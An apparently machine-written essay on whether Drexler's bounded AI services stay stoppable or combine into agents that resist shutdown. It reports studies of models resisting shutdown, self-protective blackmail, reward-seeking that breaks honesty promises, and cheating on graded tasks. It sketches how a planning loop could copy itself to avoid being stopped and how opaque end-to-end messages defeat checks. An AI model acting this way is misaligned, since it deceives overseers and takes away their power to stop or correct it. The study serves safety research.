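# Whether AI services avoid or enable unstoppable global impact

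## Why might bounded services stay stoppable?

Before 2019, most writing about very capable AI described it as an agent, a system that chooses actions over time to bring about some goal in the world. Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, instead described comprehensive AI services, a large set of systems that each deliver a bounded result with bounded time and resources. Together, these services could do any task, including making new services. People disagree about whether a world run on such services would avoid prepotent AI or reach it by another road. Prepotent AI is Andrew Critch and David Krueger's term for AI whose deployment transforms the Earth at least as much as humanity has, in a way that humanity cannot stop or reverse. An agent might become unstoppable by working to stay in operation. Drexler argues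 that a service has little reason to do this and, if its makers build it well, little ability to do it.

### Goals that end

The case begins with the orthogonality thesis, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom made well known. It holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with any goal. People usually cite it to warn that a brilliant system could pursue something worthless or terrible, but Drexler pointed out that "any goal" includes small ones. A system could translate contracts better than any human and aim only to translate a given contract correctly, by noon, on a fixed allowance of computing time.

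Instrumental goals are worth pursuing because they help with many other goals. Examples include staying in operation and gathering money, computers or influence. Many writers on AI risk expect capable agents to converge on these whatever the agents ultimately aim at. But instrumental goals help a system only if later results still count towards its success. A system that only has to deliver a translation by noon gains nothing from a data centre that comes online next month, or from staying in operation that afternoon. Drexler accepted that a wide range of goals leads to self-preservation and resource gathering, but he denied that all goals do, and argued that systems with bounded goals could together supply a full range of services. He cautioned that local incentives can still produce the same tendencies across a whole economy of services, even if no single system aims at them.

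To see how short a task must be for this to hold, suppose that each hour there is a 0.001 chance that someone shuts the system down, or roughly one shutdown for every six weeks of running. The chance of a shutdown before a task of *t* hours ends is then 1 − 0.999^*t*.

| Length of the task | Chance of a shutdown before it ends |
|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 0.0002 |
| 8 hours | 0.008 |
| 7 days | 0.15 |
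| 30 days | 0.51 |

If the system scores 1 for finishing and 0 otherwise, and chooses whatever raises its expected score, the right-hand column also shows the most it could gain, at the outset, by making shutdown impossible. On the ten-minute job, a penalty for doing so of one thousandth of the task's value outweighs that gain. On the thirty-day job, the penalty has to exceed half the task's value. Both jobs are bounded, since nothing after the deadline counts. But the deadline protects against resistance by being close compared with the usual time between shutdowns, so long bounded tasks bring back some of the reason to resist.

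A system on a ten-minute job has almost no reason to prepare against shutdown in advance, because the average chance of shutdown during the job is only 0.0002. But if the operator announces in minute five that shutdown is coming, the chance rises to nearly 1, and avoiding shutdown becomes worth almost as much as completing the task. The short deadline still limits what the system can do to avoid it in the time left.

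Tests in 2025 found that language models sometimes resisted shutdown even during short tasks. This resistance need not come from calculating that shutdown would interfere with a goal. Palat reports in *Did internet's 'evil AI' stories shape Claude’s blackmail behaviour?* that Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, traced self-protective behaviour in its own 2025 tests to internet text portraying AI as evil and interested in self-preservation. Anthropic says newer Claude models no longer behave this way. Even so, a model that has absorbed a character from fiction can resist shutdown without having any goal beyond its task, and the argument from bounded goals does not rule this out.

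One remedy for long jobs is to cut the thirty-day job into 4,320 ten-minute pieces. The chance of a shutdown somewhere in the month is still 0.51, but a system scored only on its own piece gains nothing by protecting the others, unless combining the pieces recreates the month-long aim. Another remedy is to leave the job whole and change what the system prefers. *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2025) proposes training agents to have preferences only between courses of events of the same length. Such an agent would prefer one thirty-day run to another, but would have no preference between either of them and a run that ends on day two. It would then have no reason to give anything up to reduce the 0.51 chance of shutdown in the table.

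Developers do not write a system's goals in directly. They set tasks and scores, and training produces whatever inner workings score well. In an exchange over *Behaviorist RL reward functions lead to scheming*, one participant expected little covert power-seeking from present training because it would have only a short time to bring any benefit. The other replied that training that seems likely to produce only short-term desires may accidentally produce long-term ones too. The first agreed that this was possible and objected only to treating it as certain. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, gives the first participant some support. It notes that a system can have motivations, in the thin sense that they help predict its choices, without any coherent long-term goal. Its example is a motivation to close every bracket after opening one. Bounded tasks therefore make bounded goals more likely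 but do not guarantee them.

### Training that charges for resources

A system whose aims end at noon may still have the skills to do a great deal of harm before then, or in the hands of someone who gives it a different job. Drexler responded that training a system for a bounded task with costs attached can make it less capable, and therefore less dangerous, although people usually speak of optimisation as having the opposite effect. He compared this to vehicles, since a racing car and a bus cannot do each other's jobs.

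The idea fits in a short formula. Let training maximise

*V* − λ*R* − μ*E*

where *V* is the value of the result, *R* the computing resources the system uses, *E* the size of its unintended effects on people, and λ and μ are prices that the developers choose. Training under this rule tends to keep an ability only if it adds more than it costs. A translation system that spends capacity on modelling the internal politics of its client pays λ for that capacity and gets nothing back in *V*, so the ability tends to disappear. Drexler stressed that λ need not match any market price. Developers can set it high on purpose, to shape what comes out.

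An old fear about powerful AI is that a system with a badly specified goal and strong search will find a perverse plan that works in a way nobody considered. Finding such a plan takes modelling, inference and planning, all of which use resources. A system trained with limited resources may lack both the capacity and the information for the search. Drexler applied the same reasoning to the design of AI systems. Designing a good translation system, on given machines and in an acceptably short time, is itself a bounded task, and so is designing the system that does the designing. These limits could in principle hold along a whole chain of AI systems that build other AI systems.

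However, much depends on the size of the penalties. If λ is close to zero, useless abilities carry almost no penalty and stay. An unintended effect that nobody can measure is never included in *E*. The rule also removes only abilities the task does not need, and predicting what people will approve of helps with almost every task. Drexler counted that ability as a safety asset, since a good model of human approval could flag actions that people would object to. It looks less reassuring given the 2026 training studies described below.

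### Products apart from the process that makes them

Drexler pictured AI services as products, separate from the process that develops them. He opposed the picture of a single system that learns, rewrites itself and acts in the world all at once. A finished service can run with its parameters fixed, so people use the same version they tested. If it misbehaves, they can withdraw it and replace it with an earlier or rival version. Because digital systems keep their memory in distinct hardware, developers can also have a service carry nothing over from one job to the next.

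None of this requires anyone to understand how the service works inside. Drexler thought it unwise to assume that people ever would, since deep learning produces masses of numbers that are mostly hard to interpret. He proposed controlling what information enters a system and how it connects to other services. A component cannot pass on information it never received, in training or in use, however cryptic its messages to other components may be. For example, nobody could infer a Wikipedia article from physics without language. Operators can also watch which other services a system calls. A system that organises food production will naturally call services for cooking and delivery, but a call to a service for synthesising poisons should set off an alarm.

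Keeping components separate also makes testing more informative. Developers can test a component, such as a model of human preferences, by itself and in several settings, without wondering whether a larger agent around it has reasons to deceive them. They can also build several versions independently and have them check one another, provided the versions do not collude.

Operators lose little by stopping a frozen service they have doubts about. No learning exists only in the running copy, and the developers keep the parameters and can start another copy. A copy that carries nothing from one job to the next also has no accumulated experience or influence to defend. But developers can choose not to build services this way. Drexler described his list of controls as a catalogue, without claiming that any item on it would be enough, and he wrote that no bright line divides safe services from unsafe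 agents. A company that lets its product learn continuously from its customers gives up much of this protection, even if it still calls the product a service.

### Breadth first, focus afterwards

In 2023 the AI researcher Matthew Barnett objected that AI development had reversed the order Drexler expected. Drexler's 2019 report led readers to expect narrow systems first, with general ability arriving as developers combined them. Instead, developers first train a large foundation model on broad data, at great expense, and then adapt it to many different tasks.

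The formula above helps explain why. When one model serves thousands of tasks, each task accounts for only a small share of the training cost, and general knowledge of language and the world improves the results on nearly all of them. An ability that is useless for translation is useful for other tasks. Drexler wrote that an efficient translation system would never plan a vehicle's path, but many people now get their translations from a model that can also plan the path and write the vehicle's software.

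Drexler gave up part of his report's argument the same year. He wrote that he had imagined specialised systems providing specialised services, but language models had shown that a single general technology could provide many distinct services. He also conceded that they significantly weakened, but did not destroy, his argument that an all-purpose agent would be more complicated to build. He still held that general capabilities can support focused roles. Developers still narrow a foundation model for a job by training it further on material from the field or giving it written instructions, and the narrowed version performs better, costs less and behaves more reliably. Drexler had already separated knowledge from focus in the 2019 report, where he argued that a translation system could know a great deal about the world and still only translate.

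A service built on a foundation model can still have a focused role, but it has lost the protection that came from lacking the skills to resist shutdown. Instructing it to do other things doesn't replace that protection, because instructions are easy to change. Drexler recognised this too, writing in 2023 that language models can play almost any character, including the worst sort of agent. The boundary controls still work only in part. An operator can withhold passwords, network access or a customer's files from the service, but not general knowledge of how computers and organisations work, because the model learned it before the service existed.

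In 2023, Drexler was somewhat reassured that language models had learned most of what they knew by predicting text, with relatively little trial and error in real or simulated environments. He thought that training them further on particular tasks seemed less hazardous than having them acquire general skills through extensive reinforcement learning. Developers have since moved a long way towards the latter.

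### What training on many tasks teaches

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring kinds of attempt more likely. For coding and mathematics, the grader is often a program that checks the answer. Each exercise is a bounded task in Drexler's sense, with a limited scope and a clear end. In his 2019 report, Drexler warned against confusing this process with an agent that seeks reward. Training uses scores to adjust a system, but the resulting system need not seek high scores. This is logically correct, but it doesn't settle whether systems trained this way will seek them in practice.

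*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) sets out to measure reward-seeking in AI models. A model that does whatever the grader rewards behaves identically to one that does what its developers intend, as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour. To distinguish them, the researchers, from the evaluation group Apollo Research and from OpenAI, trained two copies of the same model on different sets of invented documents. One set implied that the grader preferred one behaviour while another authority, such as the company's leadership, preferred the opposite. The other set swapped these preferences. The researchers then gave both copies the same task and measured the difference in behaviour. They planted the beliefs through training because a capable model that read them in its instructions might disbelieve them, or might recognise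 a test and adjust its behaviour to suit it.

They applied this to snapshots from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. In one test, the model had promised a supervisor to be honest and could complete a coding task only by breaking that promise. A late snapshot broke it 87 per cent of the time when the documents described the grader as rewarding task completion, and 9 per cent when they described it as rewarding honesty. For an early snapshot, the figures were 40 and 24 per cent, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training.

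A second set of tests used choices with no moral weight, such as whether to use double or single quotation marks in code. Across 14 coding evaluations, the snapshots increasingly sided with the grader over users or developers as training went on. When the documents described a conflict between two other authorities, with no grader involved, the preference stayed flat or changed comparatively little. This contrast is perhaps the study's best evidence, since it suggests that training made the model favour the grader in particular, rather than just making it more responsive to whatever it had last read. Højmark and colleagues also tested a version of gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights OpenAI has published, that had learned to cheat on its tests. It shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

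These were unfinished snapshots, and the trend was stronger on some tasks than on others. It also may not hold for other models. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to reproduce the effect on Olmo 3, an open model with published snapshots from before and after this kind of training, and did not find it. One null result on a different model doesn't show which of the two is the exception, but it is some evidence that reinforcement learning doesn't automatically produce reward-seeking.

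There is also evidence that a habit of cheating can stay confined to graded tasks. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an August 2026 study in which Anthropic deliberately trained a version of Claude on the worst training exercises it could find, many of which invited cheating. The model cheated freely on graded tasks. On alignment tests that didn't involve grading, benchmarks or hacking, it did no worse than the ordinary version, and it refused to help with a terrorist plot. It would do such things when the researchers told it that it would be graded and put a visible grader in its environment.

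How reassuring this is depends on how much of a service's work looks like a graded task. In Drexler's world much of it would, because services face acceptance tests, monitoring, feedback from use and rival systems that check their work. Højmark and colleagues also count a monitor during deployment as a grader. The arrangements meant to keep a service in bounds could therefore be the same conditions under which a reward-seeking service acts to satisfy the checks.

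This weakens the argument about stopping only for some systems. The reasoning about noon deadlines still holds for a system that seeks only a high score on the present task, because its aim ends with the task. But a system can also seek approval as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification or gaining influence later, and that aim extends beyond the task. The measurement does not distinguish between these two kinds of system. In either case, developers learn less from freezing a product and examining it if the product behaves well because it takes the examination to be a source of reward, since it may behave differently where no grader is present.

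Why would training on bounded tasks, none of which calls for an interest in graders, produce one? Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, give a mechanism, and their mathematics turns out to be the Price equation from evolutionary biology. In its simplest form, the change in how common a trait is in one round equals

Cov(*w*, *z*) / *w̄*

where *z* is 1 for answers that have the trait and 0 for the rest, *w* is the factor by which training multiplies the probability of an answer, and *w̄* is the average of that factor. A trait spreads if it tends to occur in answers that score well, whether or not anyone meant to reward it. Soubki and colleagues checked the equation on language models in training and found that its estimates closely tracked the actual changes.

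An invented example shows how quickly this can add up. Suppose a model works out what the grader checks in a fifth of its answers, and that these answers pass 60 per cent of the time while the others pass 50 per cent. If each round of training doubles the weight of passing answers, these answers get an average weight of 1.6 and the others 1.5, so their share rises from 20 to about 21 per cent after one round. If the advantage persists for fifty rounds, their share reaches 86 per cent.

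The variety of tasks matters because a habit like this helps a little on all of them. A trick that works on only one task might help more there, with its odds growing by a factor of 1.2 each round, against 1.07 for the habit. After fifty rounds on that task, the trick's odds have grown about 9,000-fold and the habit's about 29-fold, so the trick dominates. If the fifty rounds are instead split evenly over ten tasks, each with its own trick, each trick gets only five rounds and its odds grow about 2.5-fold, while the habit gets all fifty rounds and its odds still grow about 29-fold.

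*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces trait selection decomposition, a framework that quantifies the separate training pressures that make a trait more or less common. This lets researchers test arguments of this kind, which they have so far made mostly in words. The team checked the framework against several training set-ups. It predicts that, with total computing held fixed, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, including seeking reward. In an earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, reward-seeking reasoning also comes to dominate if the training tasks are varied enough, even when it starts out very rare.

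The prediction challenges the claim that training narrows a system. Drexler's reasoning holds for a product trained on one task with limited resources, where a general strategy has to compete with more efficient specialised ones. But when a foundation model trains on thousands of bounded tasks, each added task further reinforces general strategies. Researchers have measured this effect only for reward-seeking, but it would also spread persistence if persisting past obstacles helps a little in most training tasks, and a shutdown in the middle of a task is an obstacle. Developers could penalise such habits during training, if they can detect them, or train separate products on a few related tasks each. Separate products would restore much of what Drexler described in 2019, but would lose the sharing that makes foundation models cheap.

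## Can bounded services be combined into an agent that resists being stopped?

Even well-bounded services are rarely used alone. A short program can compose them by making the output of one the input of another. That program can run for years, even if no service it calls runs for more than a few minutes at a time.

### A loop around short calls

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, define an agent in a way that shows where the pieces go. An agent has a history *h* of what it has done and seen. At each step, a language model reads the history and chooses an action *a*, usually a call to some tool such as a web search. The environment returns an observation *o*, and the program adds both to the history:

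*a*ₜ = π(*h*ₜ), *o*ₜ = *E*(*a*ₜ), *h*ₜ₊₁ = *f*(*h*ₜ, *a*ₜ, *o*ₜ)

Here π is the model's rule for choosing an action, *E* is the environment and *f* is the rule for updating the history. The cycle then starts again with the longer history. The history and the program that repeats the cycle persist between cycles, but the model doesn't have to. It can be a service in Drexler's sense, which takes in some text, returns an action within a minute and retains nothing.

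Suppose an engineer wants to keep an online shop available. She starts with a planning service that takes a description of the shop's condition and returns a few next steps. She connects it to services that can carry out those steps, such as one that rents servers and one that edits the shop's code. She adds a service that evaluates the results by comparing the shop's logs with a target, and a file that stores every plan, action and evaluation for the next round of planning. Finally, she writes a loop, perhaps a dozen lines of ordinary code, that reads the file, calls the planner, passes the plan to the acting services, calls the evaluator, and repeats until the evaluator reports success. The loop would end if the goal were only to move the shop to a cheaper server. But the evaluator can never report final success at keeping the shop available, because the shop could fail tomorrow, so the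 loop keeps running.

| | One call to a service | The loop as a whole |
|---|---|---|
| When it ends | Within ten minutes | No set date |
| What it carries forward | Nothing | The whole file |
| What counts as success | The result of this call | The shop's availability, indefinitely |
| If a supplier switches off the service | The call fails | The program calls another supplier |

The last row doesn't require any interest in survival, because reliable software commonly retries a failed call and then turns to a second supplier. Suppose the loop needs four kinds of service, and each supplier has a 10 per cent chance of withdrawing in a given month, independently of the others. With one supplier for each kind, the chance of losing at least one kind is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34 per cent. With three suppliers for each, it is about 0.4 per cent.

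So far, the loop can survive the loss of its parts, but it does nothing to resist being stopped by the engineer, who can still do so easily by ending the program, deleting the file or cancelling the account that pays for the services.

### How resistance could enter the plan

The planner is the most likely source of resistance to being stopped. Suppose again that there is a 0.001 chance each hour that someone shuts the system down. Preventing shutdown would make almost no difference to a planning call that lasts ten minutes. But over a year of 8,760 hours, the loop would run for only about 1,000 hours on average before someone stopped it. If the shop is available only while the loop runs, a plan that made shutdown impossible would provide almost nine times as many hours of availability. A planner that accurately ranks plans by expected availability over the year will put such a plan near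 the top, unless its instructions or training rule it out.

The instrumental goal is then part of the plan, and the planner doesn't need to share it. One acting service might copy the loop to a second machine, which is a small, routine job with a clear end. The shop's owner would then have two programs to find and stop, even though every service had done only a bounded task.

This depends on how far ahead the planner looks. If the engineer asks only for the action that will leave the shop in the best condition ten minutes from now, preventing next month's shutdown has no value. Renewing a security certificate that expires in two weeks has no value either, so such a planner would be bad at its job. If the planner looks far enough ahead to be useful, protecting the loop also has value.

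However, the engineer can read the plan before it runs, or have another service check it, and reject any step that affects the loop itself. This would be harder with an agent that did all its planning inside one neural network. The check is weaker when a step that affects the loop also has an innocent purpose. For example, keeping a spare copy of the loop in another data centre is a sensible precaution against hardware failure, but it also makes the loop harder for its owner to stop.

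### Ngo's objection

The AI researcher Richard Ngo discussed these ideas with Drexler several times before publishing *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019). His main objection was that more powerful services are harder to make safe, while weaker ones are harder to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent.

Ngo was particularly concerned about how services would be combined. A system must understand a good deal about the world to decide which services a new task needs and in what order. He imagined an overseer service trained to do this for arbitrary tasks. It would have to start complicated plans and follow them through, so its training would probably need episodes of any length, without the short deadlines that safeguard the other services. If the overseer turned out to have a goal of its own, it could already use those services to pursue it.

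Ngo guessed that Drexler would answer that the overseer could consist of bounded services. The disagreement would then be about how well a divided overseer performs compared with an undivided one. Ngo doubted that many complex tasks divide cleanly. To write his comments, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind, revise it as he went and draw on a wide range of other knowledge. He couldn't see how to split this work between a service for understanding ideas and a service for writing essays. He also pointed out that people use mostly the same mental abilities for most tasks. If many services need the same abilities, merging the services is probably more efficient, as has largely happened in today's foundation models.

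Ngo expected services to keep merging until one system made decisions, took actions and perhaps had an unbounded goal such as maximising shareholder value. Companies might not hand over decisions in this way, but Ngo reports that Drexler agreed it would be dangerous if they did, and considered this threat more relevant than others. Ngo thought a superintelligent system of services was significantly less likely than a unified agent to cause an existential catastrophe, but his main doubt was whether the world would keep relying on services.

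### Training the parts together

Services can also become integrated while still looking separate from outside. Suppose a translator, a keyboard's autocorrect and several programs that classify text all rely on one language service. If the translator makes mistakes because the language service represents some words badly, the translator's developers have good reason to use those errors to adjust the language service too. This is end-to-end training, which uses one final score to adjust every part that contributed to it.

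Let θ₁, θ₂ and so on stand for the adjustable numbers inside each service. In separate training, developers adjust θ₁ to raise the first service's own score *V*₁, θ₂ to raise *V*₂, and so on. In end-to-end training, they adjust every θᵢ in the direction

∂*V*/∂θᵢ

which is the direction that raises a single score *V* for the whole. A planning service trained this way no longer learns to write good plans by some independent standard. It learns to produce whatever makes the acting services score well.

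One early reader of Drexler's report conjectured that if a network of services can be written as a single computation, then training it end to end makes it equivalent to some agent that maximises utility, a number attached to each possible outcome. The reader doubted that this covers every network, because services that create new services as they run may not fit into one fixed computation. The word "equivalent" also needs care, because Drexler distinguishes between being trained on a score and seeking it.

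The effect on safety checks is easier to predict. Because *V* doesn't reward the services for keeping their messages readable, a plan that began as English can turn into a list of numbers that works better but that nobody can check for a step protecting the loop. Testing each service separately also becomes less informative, because each may have learned to compensate for the others' faults.

Drexler's reply to the general argument for end-to-end training was that general capabilities consist of many tasks with many different end-to-end relationships. He thought the best way to build broad capabilities was to combine well-focused skills. This is plausible for a whole economy of services, where the keyboard and the translator share a language service but have little else to exchange. It is less convincing for the shop, where one company controls all the connections and the judge's verdict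 is an obvious candidate for *V*.

### What Drexler conceded and what he denied

Drexler wrote that AI services could be combined to implement agent behaviour, up to and including that of a single, fully general agent, and that the services would make such an agent easier to build. He thought people would probably build one unless something actively prevented it. He also considered it a real concern that coupled services might develop agent-like behaviour that nobody planned, much as evolution had produced powerful agents from simpler ancestors. He thought highly adaptive agents built to pursue open-ended goals, such as making money, posed particularly difficult problems.

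He did deny that a system made of rational agents must itself act as one agent. A well-known theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern shows that an agent whose choices meet certain conditions of consistency acts as though it were maximising the expected value of some utility function. The theorem doesn't carry over to groups. Suppose three planning services rank three plans as follows:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
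|---|---|---|---|
| Service 1 | A | B | C |
| Service 2 | B | C | A |
| Service 3 | C | A | B |

Each service is consistent, but if the services decide between plans by majority vote, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two votes to one. No utility function can describe these choices, because A would need a higher number than B, B a higher number than C, and C a higher number than A.

Drexler added that services can compete for the same job, or one can propose an action while another criticises it, and that the client benefits when they don't cooperate. He also argued that fixed services can't negotiate a common purpose, though whether services might collude is a separate question.

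His other reply was that a client can address each part of a system separately. The shop's owner could ask a rival planner for a second plan, or ask a critic what is wrong with the first one without involving the planner. If she treated the whole system as one agent, she would be wrongly assuming that she couldn't communicate with its parts separately.

I think both replies succeed against the claim that services *must* add up to one agent, but they are less reassuring about a composite that someone has built to act as one. The three voting services' choices cycle because nothing above them makes the final decision. In the shop, the planners can disagree, but if the loop carries out whichever plan the judge scores highest, the whole system's choices follow a single scale. The owner can question each part only while she has access to it. A supplier of one service sees only the calls to that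 service, and someone outside the company may see only what the whole system does.

In 2023, Drexler developed the idea of separate roles into a design he called an open agency. Some AI systems propose plans, others criticise and compare them, and people choose between them. Other systems then carry out the chosen plan within a budget and a schedule. In this design, the shop's loop would stop after planning, show the owner several plans with the critics' comments, and wait. This restores an end date, since nothing further happens until a person makes another choice.

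It is hard to decide how often the owner should choose a plan. If she chose every ten minutes, she would face 144 choices a day and would soon approve plans without reading them. If she chooses once a week, each plan has to cover a week, and the acting services need some freedom to adjust to events. Preventing shutdown would again help a plan that long succeed, and the owner depends on the critics to notice any step towards that.

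### A million steps without an error

The accumulation of errors used to be a good practical reason to doubt that small services could carry out long projects. If a system gets each step right 99 per cent of the time, its chance of getting a million steps right in a row is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁻⁴³⁶⁵. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) showed how to overcome this problem with small language models that handle one step each.

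Their method breaks the task into single steps and gives each step to a fresh call, which sees only what it needs for that step. The program asks for an answer repeatedly and counts votes until one answer leads every other by *k*. Suppose a call is right with probability *p* and, in the worst case, all wrong calls give the same wrong answer. The right answer then wins the vote with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^*k*)

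The chance of completing the whole task is the chance of getting one step right, raised to the power of the number of steps. When *p* is 0.99, a single vote gives odds of 99 to 1 in favour of the right answer, and each additional vote in its lead multiplies those odds by 99.

| Lead required | Chance of a wrong result at one step | Chance that all million steps are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁴³⁶⁵ |
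| 2 | 1 in 9,800 | 10⁻⁴⁴ |
| 3 | 1 in 970,000 | 0.36 |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 0.99 |

A lead of four takes only slightly more than four calls per step on average. The required lead grows slowly, in proportion to the logarithm of the number of steps.

Meyerson and colleagues tested the method on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, it takes 1,048,575 moves. They used GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model that isn't trained to reason at length. It got roughly one short answer in a thousand wrong, so they needed a lead of only three. Each call received the positions of the disks, the previous move and a strategy for the puzzle, and returned the next move and the new positions. The system completed the puzzle without error.

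The calculation assumes that errors are independent and that no step is much harder than the rest. Suppose that on one of the million steps the model is right only 40 per cent of the time, and its wrong answers agree. With a lead of four, the right answer wins that step about 16 per cent of the time, so the chance of completing the whole task falls from 99 per cent to about 16 per cent. Requiring a lead of eight lowers the chance further, because the wrong answer is then even more likely to win the vote.

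A milder form of this problem occurred in the experiment. The first two votes on a step were both wrong more often than they would have been if errors were independent. The researchers reduced the problem by discarding answers that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens (a token is a short piece of text), since these were signs that the model had become confused. Even so, one step took 18 rounds of voting. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) gives a way to estimate, from a small pilot, how many agents in a group contribute independent evidence. In some groups this number reaches a ceiling, after which adding voters provides no more independent evidence.

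The result weakens one side of Ngo's dilemma, since it shows that weak services can be combined to execute a very long task. But Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy themselves, and they treat finding one as a separate ability. The puzzle also has a definite right move at every step. In preliminary experiments, they had agents break a problem into parts and vote on how to divide it. The results were promising for multiplying large numbers, but that task is very different from deciding how to run a company.

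They also argue that tiny steps are good for safety, because a call that sees only one small part of a task is easier to contain and audit, and smaller models may avoid some of the harmful behaviour of more powerful ones. I find this persuasive for a single call, but the process hardly depends on any particular call. If an operator blocks one call, the program makes another. To stop the work, someone has to stop the program that counts the votes. The Hanoi program ended when the last disk reached its peg, but the voting method doesn't require a task to have an end.

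### Where teams of agents gain and lose

A consistent performance gap between teams of agents and single agents, in either direction, would help settle how far Ngo's dilemma matters, but the evidence is mixed. Kim and colleagues compared single agents with four kinds of team across 260 combinations of model, task and arrangement, giving both sides similar computing budgets. On average, teams did 0.3 per cent worse than single agents, but results varied very widely.

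Teams did best on financial analysis, where a single agent scored 0.349 on average and a team with a coordinator scored 0.631, about 81 per cent higher. One member could study company filings while another read the news and a third looked at operations, and the coordinator then combined the results. On planning tasks in Minecraft, where each move depends on the one before, every kind of team did 39 to 70 per cent worse than a single agent. A single agent could look up a recipe, place the materials and craft the object in three steps, while a team used much of its budget on messages about who should do what.

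Kim and colleagues also found that teams tend to stop helping once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45 per cent of a task. Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, point out that the statistical result behind this threshold doesn't survive a stricter correction. They tested the rule on customer service for an airline, a shop and a telephone company, with a language model playing the customer. In the team of agents, one talked to the customer, one used the database and one advised on company policy. In the 13 comparisons that passed basic validity checks, the team did worse than the single agent 12 times and tied once. Across the main set of comparisons, the team's success rate was 28 percentage points lower on average.

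This team had a serious handicap, because the agent giving the orders never saw the exact specifications of the database tools. About three quarters of its orders to change the database weren't carried out exactly as written. Still, having a policy adviser didn't measurably reduce the number of wrongful changes to the database, which matters for Drexler's hope that services will check one another. The adviser answered only when asked and couldn't veto anything, so a critic with the power to intervene might do better.

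The most favourable evidence for teams comes from Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*. They gave agents twelve hours on each of 12 difficult tasks, including writing mathematical proofs and exploiting flaws in a web browser. A program scored every attempt and kept the best. Ten teams of ten beat 100 separate agents on 10 of the 12 tasks, and beat a single team of 100 on all four tasks where the researchers tried one.

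A simple formula explains much of this. If scores follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the expected best of *N* attempts is

μ + σ*a*_*N*

where *a*_*N* is about 1.54 for ten attempts and 2.51 for a hundred. On one machine-learning task, single agents averaged 52.1 with a standard deviation of 11.8, which gives an expected best of about 82 from a hundred attempts. Teams of ten averaged 79.0 with a standard deviation of 8.5, which gives about 92 from only ten attempts. Working together raised the average by more than the smaller number of attempts cost. One huge team has just a single attempt, so it gets no benefit from luck.

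On the same task, doubling a lone agent's session from six hours to twelve raised the average by only 0.7 points, while using the extra hours for a second agent raised it by 5.4.

These teams had no manager or assigned roles. Members worked separately and shared notes on a forum, and when Wang and colleagues put one agent in charge of assigning work, the teams did worse. So the arrangement that worked better on these tasks was also one in which no particular member was essential, since the others would still have an agent's notes if someone switched it off. But all the agents worked in sealed-off environments and stopped after twelve hours, and a program could score everything they produced. Projects in the outside world often can't be scored this way, and many of their steps depend on earlier ones, as in the Minecraft tasks.

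None of these studies tests whether a world of services would stay free of agents. The single agent in Kim and colleagues' study is already a language model in a loop with tools and a memory, much like the system that runs the shop, so their results help developers choose between one such loop and several.

### From an agent to prepotent AI

A composite can also gain new abilities after its developers have finished with it. In a case described by Critch and Krueger (2020) in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Group A deploys a powerful system that manages an online service for developing machine learning. The system isn't prepotent, because it lacks some key cognitive ability. Meanwhile, Group B publishes an open-source algorithm. Group A's system learns about the algorithm, uses it to acquire the missing ability and becomes prepotent. Under the paper's definition,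 this counts as deploying prepotent AI, even though the system wasn't prepotent when Group A released it.

Neither group is solely responsible for the result. Some members of each might have seen the danger and carried on, since each group had its own reasons to continue. Critch and Krueger compare this to countries that keep emitting carbon. They call for trustworthy assessments of what publicly available algorithms and hardware could do in combination. A thousand published components make 499,500 possible pairs and about 166 million possible groups of three, so assessors would need a way to tell which combinations deserve attention.

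The example doesn't name the key ability, but it would have to be extraordinary. A system is prepotent only if the change it causes is unstoppable in a strict sense, meaning that people couldn't stop or reverse it even if all of them suddenly agreed to try. A change is unstoppable only in practice if people could stop it together but won't manage to agree or won't pay the cost. The shop's loop doesn't meet the strict test, even with spare copies and three suppliers for every service, because people could cancel its accounts, wipe its machines or turn off the data centres. Turning off the data centres would cause great losses, which might well keep people from agreeing to do it, but the test assumes that they agree.

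Critch and Krueger suggest several abilities that might let an AI system resist being stopped. One is technological autonomy, the ability to do independent science and engineering better than the world's top human experts combined. A system with this ability might build another system that is prepotent, or expand its own industry in ways people couldn't contend with, much as animals can't contend with ours. I think technological autonomy would have to include its own supply of electricity, chips and repairs for an agent that began as a set of rented services, because people could withdraw any of these that they provided.

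Another is the ability to copy itself and use up physical resources too quickly for people to intervene. This doesn't require great general intelligence. A virus can kill a much more intelligent animal just by getting past its immune system. But the copies would have to spread faster than everyone working together could stop them, and copies that need data-centre computers can spread only where those computers exist.

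The last is enough social skill to persuade or manipulate nations into giving up control of their resources, suddenly or gradually. The strict test supposes that everyone agrees, so keeping people divided wouldn't meet it. Manipulation would meet it only once people had handed over so much that they no longer had the means to take it back.

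## Would people build such agents and hand them decisions?

An agent built from services can at first control only what its owner connects it to. The danger therefore depends partly on whether people want such agents and which decisions they hand over. In 2019, Drexler predicted that open-ended agents would add little value once a full range of services existed. He also predicted that competition would push people to hand over fast, tactical choices while they kept the strategic ones.

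### What would an open-ended agent add?

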